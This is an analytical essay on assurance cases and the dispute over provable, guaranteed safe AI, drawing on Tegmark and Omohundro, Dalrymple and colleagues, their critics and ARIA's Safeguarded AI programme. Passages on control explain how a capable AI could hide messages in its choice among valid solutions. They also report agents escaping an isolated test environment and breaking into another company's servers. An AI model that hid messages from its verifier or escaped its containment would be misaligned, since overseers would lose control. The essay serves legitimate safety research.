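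Every step must be deductive, so that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Engineers often have to add another claim to achieve this. For example, they might argue that a car is safe because it handles ice, sensor errors and late braking. The conclusion follows only if there are no other hazards, so the case must also state and support that claim.

Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the stopping-distance theorem, a reviewer might object that a parked van could roll towards the car. The engineers can extend the proof to moving obstacles, or accept the doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. The case is finished when they are confident that no credible new information would change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby call this standard indefeasibility and admit that it is very demanding.

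They also separate what evidence measures from what people want to conclude from it. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning bombers and found fewer in the engines than in the fuselage. The engines needed the armour, even though it seemed natural to add it where there were more holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the data came only from aircraft that had survived. Hits to the engines were rare in the data because aircraft hit there tended not to return.

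Bloomfield and Rushby measure the strength of evidence E for a claim C partly by

log( P(E given C) / P(E given not C) ).

If a proof tool reports success whether or not the proof is correct, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero, so the report gives no reason to be more confident in the claim, even to someone who is already 99% sure of it. This measure also explains why a different kind of evidence is usually more useful than another test of the same kind. A program that has passed 1,000 tests will probably pass the next one even if it has a fault that those tests cannot detect.

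An assurance case would have been a good place to record many of the mistakes in earlier proofs, such as the unchecked proofs in Cryspen's libraries. But it doesn't produce a number that engineers can compare with a target of one in 100,000. When a regulator requires such a number, Bloomfield and Rushby state the failure rate in the claims and support it with tests and statistical arguments. They use overall confidence figures mainly to compare cases or to find the weakest part of an argument.

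Methods for calculating a single confidence figure for a whole assurance case have a poor record. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods and found that every one could give implausible results when they altered the examples its creators had used. Bloomfield and Rushby say their latest method avoids these problems, but it still needs people to judge how strong each piece of evidence is and how much the pieces overlap. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simpler method, which counts how many of the listed doubts the engineers have resolved. This count can be high even when a remaining doubt concerns a fault that could kill someone.

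Numbers can also be clearer than words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, however, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather. A written list of unresolved doubts would at least have made those concerns harder to overlook.

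There is little evidence yet about how well Assurance 2.0 works. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that at most two of the 19 practitioners in a recent study named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0, on the grounds that it might help to compare arguments even if it can't give a reliable probability.

An assurance case can also omit a doubt that nobody thought of, just as a proof can omit an assumption. Engineers who want their product approved may not look very hard for reasons to reject it, so outside reviewers and accident reports are useful. Airlines have to report incidents promptly, investigators look for the cause, and US regulators can order repairs or ground a fleet, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults this way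 makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

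## The dispute over proofs of safety for advanced AI

Some AI researchers want developers to prove that a powerful AI system is safe before anyone uses it. They think that counting failures, as engineers can do with car crashes on ice, and responding after an accident, as regulators can do by grounding a fleet, will not be enough for AI systems more capable than people. Nobody has records of how often such a system causes a disaster, and the system might search for cases that its designers left out. Critics reply that the proof would depend on a model of the world that nobody knows how to build.

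### Machines that demand a proof

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AI. However intelligent a system is, it can't prove a false statement or do something provably impossible, and a small program can check its proofs with little computation. People would therefore not have to understand or trust the AI system, as long as machines acted on its output only when given a proof that the action obeys fixed rules.

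The idea extends proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips, drones and DNA synthesis machines to require such proofs too, so that anyone attempting an attack with an engineered virus would face a check at every stage. Neural networks would help discover algorithms and proofs, but most powerful systems in use would be ordinary verified programs, because the insides of a neural network are too messy to verify. People would keep control of the specifications.

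Tegmark and Omohundro compare these guarantees to laws of physics, saying that a chip of this kind could no more run a forbidden program than a perpetual-motion machine could exist. That is true of the chip described in the proof, but a factory can build a real chip incorrectly and an attacker can alter it. Quantum key distribution relied on physical law much more directly for its security, but it could still be broken with bright light because the real detectors did not behave like the ones in the proof.

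Omohundro has since complained that people get the argument backwards. Omohundro's intended claim is that whenever a system guarantees a safety property, a formal proof of that property exists, and that writing the proof down has many benefits. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because some safe programs have no safety proof in a given mathematical theory, as Kang and Kim (2026) point out in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. As a practical answer, all three favour designing a system from the start so that someone can prove it safe.

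### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also wrote a broader and more cautious proposal with 15 others. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally using risk limits that society has chosen by collective deliberation. The verifier shows that the AI system meets the specification in the world model.

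The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate those effects. For an AI system that runs a power grid, the world model would have to include every way the system's commands could contribute to a blackout, but it could leave out the price of bread.

The guarantee need not be a proof that harm is impossible. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the computer does more calculation. Developers can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over many, if they don't know which is right. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

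| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions are hidden in the training data and the design |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Cause-and-effect models from machine learning, which people test against models written by scientists |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics |
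| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

One system can combine several levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the society around it.

### If the world model is wrong

*Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (Omohundro, 2024) invited questions about proofs of safety. In response, the researcher Jobst Heitzig wrote that every model is wrong to some extent, so it is unclear what the "guarantee" guarantees.

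Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They offer a simple calculation. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. The AI system should then meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 10,000, this gives 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A system that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Staying above 99% for a whole day would require an ε below about one in 8.6 million.

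The formula is correct if ε limits the chance of a first error at every step, but someone still has to find its value. Measuring how often the world model is wrong about ordinary actions isn't enough, because an AI system that searches thousands of plans for the one with the best predicted result may well choose a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar danger for specifications, where a measure that tracks harm well in normal situations can stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

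They also propose limiting how long a guarantee has to last. An AI system could run for a fixed period and then shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. While the system ran, a monitor would look for signs that the world model was inaccurate, and a trusted backup would take over if the monitor found any. Engineers already use these runtime methods for simpler machines.

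Some people object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate world models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a dangerous AI system needs to predict the result of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to account for every relevant effect of every plan it approves. The AI system's knowledge might also be stored in a neural network in a form that no person could audit.

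Their other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model only makes them explicit. They say that if no adequate world model is possible, then presumably nobody can ensure safety by any method. The first claim is right, and making these beliefs explicit is a real advantage of their approach. But people often get good evidence of safety without a detailed model. A clinical trial can show that a drug is safe for most patients even if nobody knows how it works, as long as future patients resemble those in the trial. That assumption could also be called a world model, but it is much simpler than the model needed for a proof about the drug's effects on the body.

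### Whether known physics is enough

Dickson (2024) gives the most detailed criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Engineers do predict how often bridges or drones will fail, but they call these predictions estimates.

Dickson's main example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the software would not fail because of its own bugs. They proved nothing about the landing, or about a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so by that estimate perfect software would have left about 80% of the risk.

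Omohundro replied that people do know the fundamental laws behind everyday life. The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity account for everything in ordinary human experience, with exceptions only in places such as black holes and the early universe. Engineers have built simpler models on these laws and use them to design bridges that almost never collapse. A computer could check that a new bridge follows the engineers' rules.

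Both sides can use bridges as an example. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspections probably helped too. This is a great success for mathematical models, but a low failure rate is closer to Dickson's "estimate" than to a proof that a bridge can't fall.

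The dispute about fundamental physics also gets more space than its importance warrants. Newton's laws are accurate enough for the stopping-distance theorem, but knowing them does not let an engineer determine whether there is ice on the road or whether the van ahead will start to roll. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this in a footnote, where they write that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to observe.

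Dickson thinks such facts can't be obtained for most of the threats that worry AI researchers. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes of an unusually simple cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Scientists at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to store a map of a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes at the same level of detail.

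Ammann, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a guarantee rarely needs such detail, because a claim can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Predicting exactly what will happen requires complete data about the starting state, but showing that something will not happen often doesn't.

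Ammann is right about the mathematics, since the stopping-distance theorem needs only a lower limit on the brakes' deceleration. The remaining dispute is whether anyone can find limits that are both true and tight enough to be useful. For example, with a single limit low enough to cover ice, cars had to drive 727 m apart.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson said the proposal's supporters hope for failure rates of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach relies on quantified probabilities and does not require a rate of zero. This is true of Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, but Dickson's description fits some of Tegmark and Omohundro's language quite well, such as their claim that it could be "provably physically impossible" for a system to break its rules.

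### Moving the difficulty

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a simpler objection. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a proof relative to a world model has not solved the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather researchers list specific dangers and ask directly whether each could happen.

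Hatfield-Dodds also argues that a large AI model contains billions of numbers, far too many for verification tools to handle, and that proofs about exact real numbers are irrelevant to the rounded numbers in a computer. Ammann largely agrees, but replies that guaranteed safe AI does not require a proof about the model's numbers, because the verifier checks what the AI system proposes to do. Someone can likewise check a route on a map without knowing how the driver thought of it.

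The main objection is harder to answer because the proof does move the difficulty to the world model. This can still be worthwhile if the new problem is easier. A world model can be much simpler than the AI system that acts in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of chess, whose rules are far simpler than a program that plays it well. Engineers can also reuse a world model for many AI systems, and outsiders can inspect it.

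Ammann's example of a useful simplification comes from a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat, which the developers handled by adding three springs to the model. Google DeepMind reported that the robot won 13 of 29 matches against people, including every match against a beginner. But as Ammann acknowledges, nobody had proved a limit on how inaccurate the three-spring model could be. A safety guarantee has to allow for such errors, even those that would lose the robot only a few points in a match it still wins.

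Ammann would handle the remaining errors with monitors and backups, as in the Simplex architecture, so that the verifier has to check only a step or two ahead.

In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but said it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This goes too far, because a sound guarantee can depend on conditions that a monitor needs to check, as the water tank's did. But monitoring works only if there is time to correct a mistake. It can help a grid operator, who can disconnect a power station when the readings look wrong, but it can't reverse the publication of a secret.

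Hatfield-Dodds objected most strongly to the lack of evidence, calling it "risible" to think that anyone could make useful over-approximations, or specify and verify interesting safety properties, and describing the whole approach as "vaporware" until someone demonstrates it. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that supporters describe the approach as suited to closed, well-understood tasks when they discuss its feasibility, but as necessary for all powerful AI when they discuss its importance.

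### Narrow tasks and human behaviour

Separating the tasks makes much of the argument clearer. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines that will not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a much narrower goal, a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the proof is mostly about a program that compares sequences of letters, so it needs hardly any biology. But it offers no protection against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

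Ammann suggests an intermediate option, a checker that would reject any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter a human cell. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating the whole body. Ammann admits that this is too hard for current science. The checker would also address only one kind of harm, and Dickson's objection was partly that a sequence can do harm in many ways.

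| Task | What the world model has to contain | What the proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse logins without a valid password | The program and the computer | Stolen passwords, altered hardware |
| Refuse to make DNA sequences on a list | The program, the machine and the list | Harmful sequences that are not on the list |
| Keep a power grid stable | The grid, with limits on demand and faults | Demand or faults beyond those limits |
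| Show that any DNA sequence is harmless | Most of human biology | Whatever biologists do not yet know |
| Ensure that a chatbot never misleads anyone | The beliefs and reactions of its readers | Almost everything that matters |

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of people that is both accurate and understandable, and they note that such a model would be a generally intelligent AI system. They propose instead that the world model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person, and that the verifier check all of them.

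This works when physics limits what a person can do. Suppose a pedestrian can run in any direction at up to 3 m/s. A car at 20 m/s takes three seconds to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², and the pedestrian can cover 9 m in that time. A proof can therefore show that the car is safe around anyone who starts more than 9 m from its path, whatever that person intends. On a narrow street, the car would have to slow down a lot. At 5 m/s it stops in 1.1 seconds, so the distance falls to 3.4 m.

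No similar limit applies to what a person might do after reading a message. If the world model includes every possible reaction, almost any message could lead to harm, and the verifier would have to reject it. If the model leaves out the harmful reactions, the proof assumes what it was supposed to show. The harm is also difficult to define. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context.

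Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It is best suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as power grids and supply chains. This concession is large because many of the feared disasters involve an AI system that persuades or deceives people. In response, Ammann proposes keeping such a system away from people and letting it communicate only through verified solutions to technical problems.

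A very capable system might still hide a message in its solution. To prevent this, the verifier could require a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys one bit. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice among them can convey ten bits, and a long series of schedules could convey a great deal more.

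A proof may also describe a different machine from the one a person is using. Dickson notes that people who use a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is the program in the proof, and that checking a DNA machine might mean taking it apart. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help, but Ammann acknowledges that people would then have to trust the hardware.

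### World models written by AI

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help with proofs, but doubted that it would help much with modelling before it became dangerous. The prediction about proofs has come true quickly. In early 2025, Ammann cited AI models that could solve 63% of a standard set of formal mathematics problems. By late 2026, AI agents had written millions of lines of proof about the library behind Signal's protocol. Finding proofs is therefore much less of an obstacle than either side had to assume when the dispute began, and more now depends on the specifications and world models.

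*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models can write a world model from a description in English. Heitzig, who had asked what the guarantee guarantees, is a co-author. Five AI models each wrote three world models for each of nine simple games, 135 in all. Each world model had to list the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of every outcome and what each player could observe.

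Of the 135, 134 passed a mechanical check that they would run and were consistent, for example that their probabilities added up to one. When the researchers compared these 134 with reference versions they had written themselves, ignoring differences in names and order, only 28 matched exactly.

| AI model | Share of the reference it reproduced | Share of its own version that the reference supports | Exact matches out of 27 |
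|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 14% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 27% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | 49% | 8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 45% | 9 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 43% | 41% | 6 |

The AI models tended to add behaviour that was not in the reference. In a game with two permitted bids, Claude Opus 5 invented two more that the rules excluded, and its version of the game grew to 101 states. A safe over-approximation can contain extra behaviour, but it must also include everything the real system can do, and on average these world models reproduced less than half of the reference.

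In more open-ended situations, four of the five AI models mostly left things out, which is more dangerous. Their world models also changed with details that may have been irrelevant. In one scenario, Llama's world model had 8 states when the description named India and 16 when it named the United States. An automatic checklist of what each world model should mention barely detected such changes.

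The study does not show that AI cannot write good world models. In the game tests, the researchers switched off the AI models' step-by-step reasoning and counted first attempts or versions repaired only for mechanical faults. Two different world models can both be reasonable, and the comparison penalises a version that divides the same situation into finer states. The scores depended more on the game than on the AI model, which suggests that some games allow several good descriptions. Djaffal and colleagues did not test whether the differences would have led to unsafe decisions.

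The result still matters for guaranteed safe AI, because a verifier would accept any of the 134 as a starting point and could produce a valid proof about the wrong game. Dalrymple and colleagues and Ammann both want human experts to audit world models. That is easy for a game with a handful of states, but auditors would need good tools and a lot of time to check a model of a national power grid.

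### Isolation that failed

A verifier can control an AI system only if all of the system's outputs pass through it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a supposedly isolated environment and broke into another company's servers, although OpenAI had tested the isolation beforehand.

Nobody had proved that this environment was secure, so the incident is not evidence against proofs. If anything, it supports the argument that testing alone is not enough. Kang and Kim connect this with Dijkstra's remark about testing: one successful escape proves that a system is unsafe, but failed attempts prove it safe only if someone knows that they cover every possible way to escape.

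Kang and Kim then ask what would remain uncertain even with a proof of isolation. The proof checker might contain a bug, or the mathematical theory behind it might be inconsistent. The definition of "escape" might leave out something that people care about. The system in use might also differ from the one described in the proof, perhaps because it has a connection that the description omits. Mathematicians also face the first three risks, but the fourth arises only in proofs about real systems, and Kang and Kim stress that an adversary will test for such differences.

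Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying safe behaviour faces fundamental limits. Young also reports a proof that even simplified versions of checking a system's own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Results of this kind concern all possible systems, so they do not prevent engineers from proving something about one system designed to be easy to check.

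### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, started it in 2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to control the risks of other AI systems. ARIA hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. One group would develop the mathematical tools, another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply both in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

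ARIA has since moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to the mathematical tools. It also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical equipment, and made cybersecurity the programme's main focus instead. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons: AI had progressed faster than the programme expected, and an international agreement to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that events disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can run the same AI without one.

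Neither explanation is that world models of physical systems had proved too difficult, so the change is not an admission that the critics were right. But it moves the programme towards the tasks on which critics and supporters agree most. Software runs in an environment that people have built and can describe precisely, and even Dickson expected verification to be useful there. A funding call in 2026 asked for teams to verify security-critical components and for other teams to attack them, which should give better evidence than further written debate.

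The physical applications have produced less so far. ARIA highlights a project on medicine supply chains, whose researchers interviewed more than 80 professionals, modelled the supply chains mathematically and identified promising uses. They are now working with companies to build and test systems. ARIA does not report that any of these systems is in use with a quantitative safety guarantee, so Hatfield-Dodds's demand for a demonstration remains unmet outside software. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

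Ammann's revised plan also accepts much of the objection that proofs only move the difficulty elsewhere. It says that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust becomes concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples, and decide which parts of a large world model they most need to read.
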